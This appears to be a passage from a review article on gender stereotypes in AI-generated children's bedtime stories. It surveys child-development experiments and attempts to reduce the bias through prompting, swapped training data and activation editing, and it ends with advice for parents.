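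For a fair test, researchers would give parents the same prompt as the models, ask half to write for a daughter and half for a son, and count the words in the same way. If parents' stories for sons contained 8.5% more agency words than their stories for daughters, the models in Muthukumarana and colleagues' study would be reproducing the parents' difference. If parents' stories differed by 3%, the models would be amplifying the difference, and if they differed by 20%, the models would be weakening it.

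## Effects of gendered stories on children

None of the studies of AI-generated stories included children as participants. Muthukumarana and colleagues write that bedtime stories can shape how children see social roles, but they analyzed only the stories. Studies of published books often have the same limitation. In *Mr. Active and Little Miss Passive?*, Pownall and Heflick (2023) analyzed 81 books from the British Mr. Men and Little Miss series. They classed 44 of the Mr. Men as active and 2 as passive, compared with 16 active and 17 passive Little Misses. They also surveyed adults, but no children.

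Pownall and Heflick write that research "consistently demonstrates" that gender stereotypes help shape children's self-concept, citing *Do storybooks really break children's gender stereotypes?* (Abad and Pruden, 2013). That short review is much more tentative, describing some results as mixed and ending with a list of open questions.

Children notice when a story links an activity with one sex, and there is fair evidence that a single story can change the answers they give a few minutes later. There is little evidence that repeated stories shape lasting beliefs.

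### Learning from a story who does what

The experiment closest to a generated bedtime story is in *The effects of gendered information in stories on preschool children's development* (Seitz, Lenhart and Rübsam, 2020). Each of 40 German children aged three to six heard 28 stories, which averaged 119 words. Each story mentioned a made-up activity or object, such as "bilago," three times. Because the word was new, the children could have no stereotype about it.

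In half the stories, the hero had an ordinary boy's or girl's name and the setting was neutral. In the other half, the hero had an invented name, such as "Zure," and the story mentioned things that children associate with boys or with girls. After each story, the child said whether the new thing was for boys (scored 1), for girls (−1) or for both (0).

The average score was 0.51 higher after stories about a boy than after stories about a girl. This is equivalent to about half of the answers moving one step, for example from "both" to "boys." The setting made a smaller difference (0.18).

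About four months later, the same children heard stories in which both the hero and the setting were gendered, and answered on a five-step scale. When the two matched, the gap between stories about boys and stories about girls was about 1.6 steps. When they didn't match, as in a story about a girl in a stereotypically masculine setting, the children's answers still followed the hero's gender, but the gap fell to about 0.5 steps.

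This is good evidence that young children use the hero's sex to decide who an unfamiliar activity is for. It also suggests that researchers should worry at least as much about who the hero is as about the adjectives used to describe characters. If most of the characters who explore caves are boys, a child may conclude that exploring caves is for boys, even if the story never calls anyone brave.

However, the researchers asked "for boys or for girls?" after every story, which may have led the children to look for gender. The experiment also used made-up words, which the children had no prior associations with, so its results may not apply to traits like bravery, which five-year-olds have already seen in many characters of both sexes.

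The experiment also doesn't show that children notice small differences across many stories. A daughter mostly hears stories written for her, so she can't compare them with those a model would have written for a son. She can compare the girls and boys within her own stories, but the large audits don't count words separately for female and male characters.

Children also don't always remember stories accurately. Abad and Pruden describe an experiment by Frawley (2008) in which first and fourth graders retold two books. Some children changed counter-stereotypical details to fit gender stereotypes, and kept doing so after the researcher corrected them. Other experiments found the opposite. In one, 32 preschoolers preferred the stereotypical story but remembered the other one better, perhaps because it was more surprising.

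### Answers a few minutes later

*Exposure to stereotype-relevant stories shapes children's implicit gender stereotypes* (Block, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) is the best test of whether hearing stories in a single sitting affects children's gender stereotypes. The final sample was 336 children aged 6 to 11, recruited at a science center in North America. A researcher read each child two short stories about a boy and a girl who grow up to work in the field they loved as children. In the stereotypical version, the boys loved math and the girls loved reading. The counter-stereotypical version swapped the subjects, and a neutral version was about swimming and tennis.

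The children then took an implicit association test, which infers a belief from reaction times. In one round, the child presses one button for boys and math words and another for girls and reading words. In another round, the pairings are swapped. A child who responds faster when math is paired with boys gets a positive score, and a score of zero means no association either way.

The average score was 0.20 after the stereotypical stories, 0.10 after the neutral ones and 0.02 after the counter-stereotypical ones. To compare groups, psychologists often divide the difference between the averages by the standard deviation:

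*d* = (0.20 − 0.02) / 0.37 = 0.49.

If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen child who had heard the stereotypical stories would score higher than a randomly chosen child who had heard the swapped ones about 64% of the time. If the stories had no effect, this would be 50%.

Stereotypical stories also raised scores compared with neutral ones (*d* = 0.30). The drop after counter-stereotypical stories was smaller (*d* = 0.21) and could have been due to chance. Block and colleagues suggest that avoiding stereotypical stories might therefore matter as much as adding counter-stereotypical ones. This conclusion is premature because they tested the neutral group a few months after the others and did not randomly assign children to it.

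The stories had no detectable effect on how strongly the children associated math with themselves, how much they said they liked it, or how good they thought they were at it. A girl could associate math more strongly with boys after the stories without liking it any less herself.

Other experiments show a similar split between children's beliefs about boys and girls in general and their own tastes. In *Peer Toy Play as a Gateway to Children's Gender Flexibility* (Spinner, Cameron and Calogero, 2018), 82 British children aged four to seven looked at magazine pictures of a boy and a girl with toys. Some saw the girl with a toy pony and the boy with a car, and others saw the toys swapped. Children who saw the swapped toys were more flexible about who could play with which toys and whom they would choose as a playmate, but their own favorite toys were no different.

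Spinner and colleagues had no neutral group and didn't test the children beforehand, so the stereotypical pictures could have caused the whole difference. King, Scott and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in *Counterstereotyping can change children's thinking about boys' and girls' toy preferences*, though they used videos of a teacher instead of stories. In four experiments, they tested 373 American children aged four to seven before and after the videos.

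In the first experiment, 49 children guessed how much eight unfamiliar children would like a toy associated with the other sex. The scale ran from 0 to 16, and higher scores meant less stereotypical guesses. The average score rose from 8.5 to 10.8 after children heard "girls like trucks" and "boys like dolls." It fell from 6.8 to 5.3 in a comparison group that heard about apples and oranges.

Later versions used sentences like "this kid likes dolls," which had about the same effect as "boys like dolls." This matters for stories because they usually show what one child does rather than make claims about all boys. But the children may partly have been repeating what a teacher had just told them. Block and colleagues' reaction-time test is less open to that objection.

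The evidence on what children choose for themselves is mixed. In the second experiment by Seitz and colleagues, girls were about 25 percentage points more likely to want to try the new activity if the hero was a girl. The corresponding difference for boys was about 10 points and could have been chance, though only 16 boys took part. In a much older experiment, Ashton (1983) gave two- to five-year-olds a choice of toys after one story. Abad and Pruden report that the counter-stereotypical stories in Ashton's experiment led children to play more with toys associated with the other sex, while Spinner and colleagues report that the children preferred neutral toys. Because these accounts differ, readers would need to check the original paper before relying on the experiment.

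King and colleagues call the earlier results mixed, citing three studies that changed children's stereotypes about jobs or musical instruments and three that did not. The unsuccessful studies didn't exactly repeat the successful ones, so they don't show that any particular result was false. In their narrative review, *Does Exposure to Counterstereotypical Role Models Influence Girls' and Women's Gender Stereotypes*, Olsson and Martiny (2018) conclude that counterstereotypical characters generally reduce girls' stereotypes, with some exceptions. The review doesn't calculate an average effect. There appears to be no meta-analysis of the story experiments, so nobody has a reliable estimate of the typical effect or of how many failures went unpublished.

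### Weeks and months of reading

Some researchers have followed children for longer. These are the main studies that Abad and Pruden and Spinner and colleagues describe:

| Children | What they read or heard | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 preschoolers with very stereotypical play | Two counter-stereotypical books, over four months | Some played more with toys associated with the other sex, mainly girls |
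| 111 third and fourth graders | Stories about girls and women in unusual roles, over four weeks | They thought girls could do more of the activities in the stories |
| Children aged 4 to 6 | Six books with class activities, over two months | They considered more jobs and activities suitable for both sexes |
| First graders | A gender-fair reading textbook, for a school year | They considered more activities suitable for both sexes than children with a stereotypical textbook |
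| Zimbabwean girls in grades 4 to 7 | Biographies of women in unusual careers, for a year | Over 73% switched from a traditional career goal to a non-traditional one |

In the Zimbabwean study, far more of the girls given the biographies changed their plans than girls in the comparison group. But they still thought that some household tasks were only for women, and that married women shouldn't take jobs that kept them from their duties at home. The biographies were about careers, and they changed the girls' views on careers but apparently little else. If that is typical, a generated story about a girl who fixes a rocket might affect a child's ideas about rockets without changing her view of who should cook.

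It is also hard to isolate the effect of the stories in these studies. In the two-month program, teachers led activities about the same themes, so the discussion could have caused much of the effect. Eight preschoolers are too few to show what most children would do. The textbook study is the closest to ordinary reading because it compared two kinds of book over a whole year. But it was a natural experiment, so the two groups of children may have differed in other ways.

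None of this shows that the changes last. In a 1976 experiment by Flerx, Fidler and Rogers, preschoolers held fewer stereotypes at first, but the effect was no longer evident a week later. In 2013, Abad and Pruden knew of no study that had established a long-lasting change. In 2022, Block and colleagues still listed duration as a question for future research.

Research on racial bias offers some hints about how long stories affect children's biases, though race and gender may work differently. Block and colleagues cite research in which stories about admirable Black characters reduced children's implicit racial bias for up to an hour, and television programs reduced it for up to four weeks. In adults, the effects of several brief online exercises were gone after 24 hours.

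Most of the longer studies also tested whether unusual stories weaken stereotypes. The worry about language models is that ordinary stories strengthen stereotypes, which is harder to study because few parents would agree to have their children hear deliberately sexist stories for a year.

### How a generated story compares with an experimental one

The experiments used much stronger stereotypes than the audits found. In Block and colleagues' stereotypical stories, every boy loved math and every girl loved reading. In the bedtime stories that Rooein and colleagues collected from GPT-4o, the correlation between requesting a story for a son and getting a brave hero was 0.14. Brave heroes were therefore at most about 14 percentage points more common in sons' stories than in daughters', whereas the equivalent gap between boys and girls in Block and colleagues' stories was 100 points.

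On this crude scale, a generated story contains about a seventh of the experimental dose. If the effect shrank in proportion, *d* would fall from 0.49 to about 0.07. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, researchers would need about 3,200 children in each of two groups, compared with about 65 for an effect of 0.49. No experiment described here was nearly that large, so even a well-run study of similar size could easily miss a real effect of generated stories.

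Word counts across sixteen models imply that a 150-word story for a son has 0.4 more agency words than one for a daughter. With one bedtime story a night, a son would hear about 1,910 agency words in a year and a daughter about 1,760, a difference of about 150. Repetition makes the difference more reliable but not proportionally larger.

Whether small effects build up depends largely on how quickly they fade. Suppose that each story shifts a belief by an amount *a*, and that a fraction *r* of any shift survives until the next night. After many nights, the total shift approaches

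*a* + *ar* + *ar*² + … = *a* / (1 − *r*).

If none of a story's effect remains by the next night, as with the adult exercises on racial bias, the total never exceeds the effect of one story. If 5% of the effect remains after a week, *r*, the fraction that remains from one night to the next, is about 0.65, and the total levels off at about three times the effect of one story. If 99% remains each night, the total levels off at a hundred times the effect of one story. Nobody has measured *r* for bedtime stories. The formula is also too simple, because a child who has already heard about fifty brave girls may learn little from hearing about another.

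Other influences could easily outweigh a difference this small. *Syntactic and semantic gender biases in the language on children's television* covers 6,600 episodes of 98 programs from 1960 to 2018. Words for men and boys named the one performing an action more often than words for women and girls did, and this difference did not shrink over the period. Parents also convey messages about gender, even while reading with their children. *Kids and Girls* (2025), a study of how parents talk to young children, reports that they convey a male default. For part of the study, researchers recorded 192 parents and children discussing a picture book whose text had no gender labels.

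Television, parents and generated stories often convey similar ideas about gender, so a child may learn from their combined influence. Stories could contribute to that influence even if their own effect is too small to detect. This would not justify alarm about one bedtime story, but it would be a reasonable concern for a developer whose model writes millions of them.

### When the child is the hero

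A generated story might influence a child more than a printed book would, because its hero can have the child's own name, age and favorite animal. None of the experiments here tested this kind of personalization, so its effect on gender beliefs is unknown.

A story whose hero shares a girl's name might influence her more than one about another child. In the experiments by Seitz and colleagues, the hero's sex influenced children more than the setting did, and girls were keener to copy a girl. The stories by Block and colleagues were about other children, and they affected listeners' beliefs about boys and girls but not how listeners saw themselves. A girl named Maya who hears that "Maya" is clever and brave might instead draw a conclusion about herself and none about girls in general. That could help or harm her, depending on whether the story gives her adventures or keeps her in the garden.

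Researchers could separate these possibilities by giving children the same story with their own name, another name of the same sex or a name of the other sex. They would then ask the children who the activity is for and whether they want to try it, and ask again a month later.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested children's gender beliefs after they heard AI-generated stories. Early research on how children respond to these stories has examined other questions. Ratner and colleagues (2025), in *ELT Journal*, studied shared reading, engagement and comprehension, particularly among children learning English. One child asked, "Did a robot write that?" It isn't clear whether children would take an AI-generated story more or less seriously than a teacher's.

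The effects of personalized stories will also depend largely on what parents choose. Pownall and Heflick asked 53 parents of daughters to choose between two books, and 44 preferred *Little Miss Brainy* to *Little Miss Princess*. The parents were mostly women who had volunteered online, and their choice was hypothetical, so the share who would actually choose *Little Miss Brainy* is probably lower. One parent who chose the princess book said her eldest daughter loved princesses and would find it far more interesting. A parent who enters the same preference into a story generator can get a new princess story every night instead of a single printed book.

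## Attempts to reduce the difference

Researchers don't agree on what a fair set of children's stories would look like. A developer could aim for the same stories for girls and boys, equal numbers of male and female heroes, heroes of unstated gender, or stories that deliberately contradict stereotypes. A model can meet one of these aims and fail another. For example, it could tell girls and boys the same stories but make every hero male.

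### What to aim for

Identical treatment is the easiest aim to check, because stories from matched prompts should differ only by chance. But a model can achieve it by writing equally dull stories for everyone, as the smallest model in the eight-language study nearly did. Identical treatment would also rule out giving girls more heroines and boys more heroes, even though this may be good for children. *Will the Prince Get True Love's Kiss?* (Chance, Yin and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1993 study by Westland in which girls and boys aged 9 to 11 both benefited from stories with a hero of their own gender. Muthukumarana and colleagues propose a looser standard, which lets the stories differ as long as the child's gender alone doesn't narrow what the characters can do.

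Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, argue that stories about work should have as many women as men in every occupation, even when the real workforce does not. Copying the workforce would repeat the effects of past discrimination, while equal shares ensure that readers see both sexes in every job. However, a fixed quota ignores context. Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025), in *More of the Same*, recall that Google had to apologize when Gemini drew American Founding Fathers who appeared to be Black, Asian or Indigenous. This is a smaller problem for bedtime stories than for biographies, because a fairy tale has no historical record to contradict.

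Leaving gender unstated lets children imagine the hero as they like. According to Finkley and colleagues, some authors choose animals to create a universal character. When models chose animals, however, female characters nearly disappeared. Leaving gender unstated would also be awkward in Spanish or Russian, where adjectives often reveal a character's gender. Finkley and colleagues welcome gender-neutral language, but they want audits to count neutral characters without treating neutrality as the goal.

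Deliberately writing characters who defy stereotypes has the most direct support from research with children, at least for the answers children give a few minutes after a story. This approach can also go too far, as when GPT-3.5 made 97% of its doctors women. A girl who heard only about girls who repair rockets would also have a narrow choice of heroines.

Some parents may want gendered stories, because they hold traditional views or because their daughter loves princesses. A developer who removed every difference would be overriding them. But a fairness rule could apply only to requests that don't specify how to portray boys or girls, and a parent can ask for a princess in a few words. The current defaults are harder to defend as the parents' choice. Researchers needed thousands of stories to measure some of the differences, so few parents can have noticed those and decided to keep them.

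### Telling the model to be fair

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt, and its wording seems to matter. Le Jeune and colleagues compared three prompts for a short story: one with no instruction about fairness, one that encouraged diverse and inclusive characters, and one that forbade stereotypical depictions. Forbidding stereotypes tended to produce fewer associations between characters' traits, including fewer that human raters considered harmful. Encouraging diversity did about as well as giving no instruction.

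One possible reason is that a request for diversity changes who is in the story without changing what the model associates with them. All 23 models in the study linked non-binary characters with arts and creative work, so asking for more non-binary characters could produce more non-binary artists.

These were general stories, and the result may not apply to differences as small as those between stories for daughters and sons. Nobody appears to have published a test of an instruction such as "avoid gender stereotypes" in matched requests for children's stories. The experiment would be easy, but researchers would need to count heroines as well as words about kindness and initiative. Gao and Kreiss found that mentioning gender in a prompt made models use "they" more often, so the instruction might close the gap in wording partly by removing girls and boys from the stories.

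Better models may not help either. Le Jeune and colleagues detected no difference in harmful associations between small and large models, and models that users ranked higher had slightly more of these associations.

### Showing a model its own record

Dimgba and colleagues tried a more elaborate kind of prompting on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4 Turbo, all of which newer models have since replaced. Their stories were about meeting people at work and weren't written for children. They covered 25 occupational groups and used three methods:

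1. With no instruction about balance, they asked for 24 stories about 24 professionals, each with a gender and an ethnicity.
2. With a plain instruction, they added that the stories should have an "equal and balanced proportion of ethnicities and genders."
3. With explanations, they counted the characters from the first method, showed the model the totals and asked it to explain them. They then requested 24 new stories, repeating the call for balance and telling the model to take its own explanation into account.

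They chose the words "equal and balanced" because GPT-4 had given several different meanings for "fair" and "unbiased." This table shows in how many of the 25 groups the model wrote about exactly 12 women and 12 men:

| Model | No instruction | Plain instruction | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 16 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 21 | 17 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 10 | 11 | 8 |

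The plain instruction clearly helped Llama. When the explanations were added, the number of groups rose by five for Claude and fell by four for Llama and three for GPT-4 Turbo. Changes of that size could be chance, since each figure comes from only 25 batches. There is little evidence that the explanations add anything to the plain instruction for gender.

Dimgba and colleagues report better results for ethnicity and for combinations of ethnicity and gender, such as Hispanic women. In Llama's stories, all eight combinations were closer to equal shares when the prompt included explanations than when it gave only the plain instruction. But the prompt with explanations also asked for balanced genders "within each ethnicity," which the plain instruction did not. This request could account for some or all of the improvement.

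It is also unclear whether the explanations were true. Claude's answer attributed its many White and Asian managers to the stories in its training data, while GPT-4 Turbo's described its characters as a deliberate attempt at diversity. Dimgba and colleagues treat these answers as useful text and don't assume that the models have insight into themselves. Giving the model the totals without an explanation would show whether the explanation matters.

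The models were already good at balancing before anyone asked them to. If each character's gender were a coin toss, the chance of exactly 12 women in 24 stories would be

24! / (12! × 12! × 2²⁴) = 16%,

or about 4 groups out of 25. With no instruction, the models managed 8 to 11, and 51.5% of their characters were women. When Chen and colleagues asked for characters one at a time, most models chose women at least 65% of the time. A likely reason is that a model writing 24 stories in a single answer can take the earlier ones into account.

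A parent who requests one story a night gives the model no such opportunity. Batching also shortened each story to between one and three sentences, while a single request often produced more than 800 words.

### Training on fairy tales with the roles swapped

Developers can also change a model's training data. Chance and colleagues made a second version of each of 278 fairy tales, in which kings became queens and princesses became princes. Researchers call this counterfactual data augmentation.

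Suppose the brave character is a boy in 60 of 100 tales and a girl in 40. In the swapped copies, the brave character is a girl in 60 and a boy in 40. Together, the two sets contain 100 brave boys and 100 brave girls, so a model trained on both has no basis in those tales for linking bravery to either sex. Training on the swapped copies alone would teach the model the reverse of the stereotype.

The swapping is difficult, and the researchers tried three methods. The first used a fixed list of word pairs, such as "heir" and "heiress." The program needed a special rule for "her," which becomes "him" in "the witch saw her" but "his" in "her crown." The researchers left names unchanged to break the link between names and gender, so Cinderella became "he."

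The second method was to have GPT-3.5 rewrite the text. This covered more words but was less reliable. GPT-3.5 often failed to change "father" to "mother," and it treated "angel" and "demon" as a gendered pair. In one tale, a man goes to battle. When GPT-3.5 made the character a woman, it added a stereotype by changing the plot so that she avoided the war.

The third method combined the other two. A program looked up each noun and pronoun in a growing list and sent GPT-3.5 only the words that were not yet on it. One of the researchers checked 50 samples from each of the two methods that used GPT-3.5. The quality of the swaps averaged 4.64 out of 5 with the combined method and 4.08 with full rewriting, though the combined method made more grammatical mistakes.

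### What the training changed

Chance and colleagues trained two older language models, T5 and BART, to answer questions about the tales. They did not train either one to write stories. The score measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the model's answer in the same order. If the correct answer is "the old king" and the model answers "the king," it scores 80 out of 100. These are T5's average scores, using the fixed list of word pairs for the swaps:

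| Tales used for training | Questions about original tales | Questions about swapped tales |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.3 | 64.4 |
| Swapped | 64.6 | 64.8 |
| Half of each | 65.0 | 65.1 |
| All of both | 64.8 | 64.6 |

After training on the original tales, T5 did slightly worse on swapped tales than on the originals, but the gap disappeared when half of the training tales were swapped. This is consistent with T5 relying a little on gender stereotypes. However, the gap was less than one point on a test of about 1,000 questions, and Chance and colleagues acknowledge that the test was too small to detect many differences reliably. BART's results were less consistent, and it sometimes scored higher on swapped tales even after training only on the originals.

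In a separate test that involved no training, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 part of an original or swapped tale and asked it to write a new children's story inspired by it. One person scored 30 pairs of stories, starting each story at 6 points and subtracting points for faults. Stories based on the originals averaged 4.93, and those based on swapped tales averaged 5.67.

Little of that improvement came from reducing stereotypes. The annotator subtracted about five points for stereotypes across all 30 stories based on the original tales, and none for the stories based on the swapped tales. The largest gain, about ten points, was in logic. Swapping the sexes shouldn't make a plot more logical, so chance or the annotator's expectations may have affected the scores.

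The annotator also noticed that stories based on the original tales often emphasized looks, while those based on the swapped tales emphasized personality. A remedy should produce this kind of change, and the observation is worth testing with more stories and several readers who don't know which version each story is based on.

### More women, described as before

Including as many heroines as heroes would not be enough to remove the difference if models still described heroines as they did before. Mickel and colleagues tested this with biographies and profiles of imaginary people in 63 occupations, written by GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B. When the prompt didn't state a gender, women outnumbered men on average, even across the jobs that men dominate in the United States. In an earlier version of the paper, they noted that this shift toward women was largely absent in manual jobs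 such as plumber and carpenter.

The researchers then asked whether the women in these texts resembled the women that the models wrote about when the prompt specified "a woman." For each occupation, they found the words that distinguished women from men and turned them into vectors. They measured the distance from one set of words, *S*, to another, *T*, as

*D*(*S*, *T*) = average, over the words in *S*, of the distance to the nearest word in *T*.

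The score for *S* is

*D*(*S*, words for specified women) − *D*(*S*, words for specified men).

A negative score means the words are closer to those for specified women. For example, if the only word in *S* is "empathy," and its nearest neighbor is 0.2 away among the words for women and 0.5 away among those for men, the score is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3.

In every occupation and model that could be tested, the score was negative for women and positive for men. So when a model writes a doctor's biography about a woman, it also tends to use different words than it would for a man. GPT-4o mini wrote about more women than the older GPT-3.5 did, but the pattern was stronger in it on average.

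Words related to empathy, yoga, passion and inspiration were more typical of women, and words related to sports were more typical of men. The earlier version also found more words about appearance for women, which matches the results for children's stories. Words about family were more typical of men, contrary to the stereotype.

Some of the interpretation is debatable. Mickel and colleagues count words like "awards" and "prestigious" as potentially harmful to women because they can suggest that individual effort is enough to overcome discrimination. But if those words had been more typical of men, critics could have called that a stereotype too. The scores also show only that a difference exists, not how noticeable it would be to a reader.

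Their main warning, that including more women can also increase the number of stereotyped descriptions, is still sound. Suppose 30% of biographies of women contain a stereotyped description. If 50 of 100 biographies are about women, 15 will contain one. If a developer raises the number of women to 80 and changes nothing else, 24 will. A developer who adds heroines to children's stories should therefore also check what those heroines are like and what they do.

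### Editing the model's internal state

Another approach would be to change the model's internal computation. A language model turns each piece of text in a prompt into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises them layer by layer. If a few of these numbers carried the child's gender into the story, a developer might be able to edit them without retraining the model. Muthukumarana and colleagues looked for such activations in Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers.

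The researchers first tested whether they could identify the child's gender from the model's activations. On prompts for countries it had not been trained on, a program that read the activations was 99.75% accurate at layer 7, 99.87% at layer 14 and 100% at layer 21. This high accuracy is unsurprising because the prompt states the gender. The result shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it to choose words about bravery or kindness.

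To test that, the researchers gave the model a prompt for a son. At one of the three layers, they replaced the activations at the end of the prompt with those from the matching prompt for a daughter, then let the model write. They also did the reverse. If these activations controlled the stereotype, a son's story should have become more like a daughter's.

Any disturbance could change a story, however. The researchers therefore ran a control in which they altered the activations by the same total amount in a random direction. The effect of a swap is

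word rate after the swap − word rate after the random change.

Without any editing, sons' stories had 4.8 more agency words and 9.0 fewer communion words per 1,000 than daughters' stories. A complete transfer would have moved the rates by about those amounts, but no swap moved agency by more than about 1.0 or communion by more than about 1.4 on average, compared with the control.

There were 12 tests, one for each combination of three layers, two word lists and two directions. If the swaps had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% level would be

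1 − 0.95¹² = 46%.

The researchers used a correction that multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, which raised it from 0.062 to 0.744, far from significant. That p-value came from a swap that should have made communion words rarer in daughters' stories, but these words were slightly more common after the swap.

Judging by the margins of error, none of the swaps transferred more than about half of the difference in agency or a fifth of the difference in communion. The activations may still play a part, because a smaller effect could have gone undetected.

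The swap also changed only one position in the prompt, at one layer at a time. The original word for the child's gender stayed in the prompt, and a language model can use the whole prompt when it picks each new word. Several positions or layers could also carry the gender information together, so that changing one has little effect. Even a successful swap would only have given daughters the stories meant for sons, and a developer would still have to decide whether those were the right stories.

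### What a parent can do now

No study has followed parents who tried to get less stereotyped stories, so any advice to them is partly inference. Parents do have one advantage over developers, because they need only a single output. Mickel and colleagues point out in the earlier version of their paper that prompting can change a single output without removing the bias in the model.

The surest way to keep the words "son" and "daughter" from influencing a story is to leave them out of the prompt, although a name or saved details from earlier chats may still reveal the child's gender. It then helps to specify the hero's gender, especially for an animal such as a bear, because the model may otherwise make the hero male.

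It also makes sense to state the child's interests and the hero's traits, which leaves fewer details to the model. A request for a hero who is both daring and caring is a reasonable start, since Masoudian and colleagues found that traits with opposite stereotypes can offset each other's effect on the characters' gender. Nobody has tested whether naming traits also narrows the gap between stories for daughters and stories for sons. The parent can also specify who solves the problem, since Raffini and colleagues found stories in which a strong heroine still needed a man to save her.

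Judging by the results for general stories, adding "avoid gender stereotypes" to a prompt probably works better than adding "be inclusive." For a week of bedtime stories, a parent could first ask for a list of ideas with equal numbers of heroes and heroines, then request each story separately. The models in the experiment by Dimgba and colleagues were fairly good at balancing a batch, and requesting the stories separately would avoid the very short ones.

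The most dependable way to reduce the difference is to read the draft and edit it. Swapping the names and pronouns is a quick test for stereotypes, because a scene that seems odd with a boy in the girl's place may rest on one. The swap can also fix the story by giving a girl the same adventure the model wrote for a boy. A parent who asks a chatbot to make the swap should check that it hasn't also changed what the character does.
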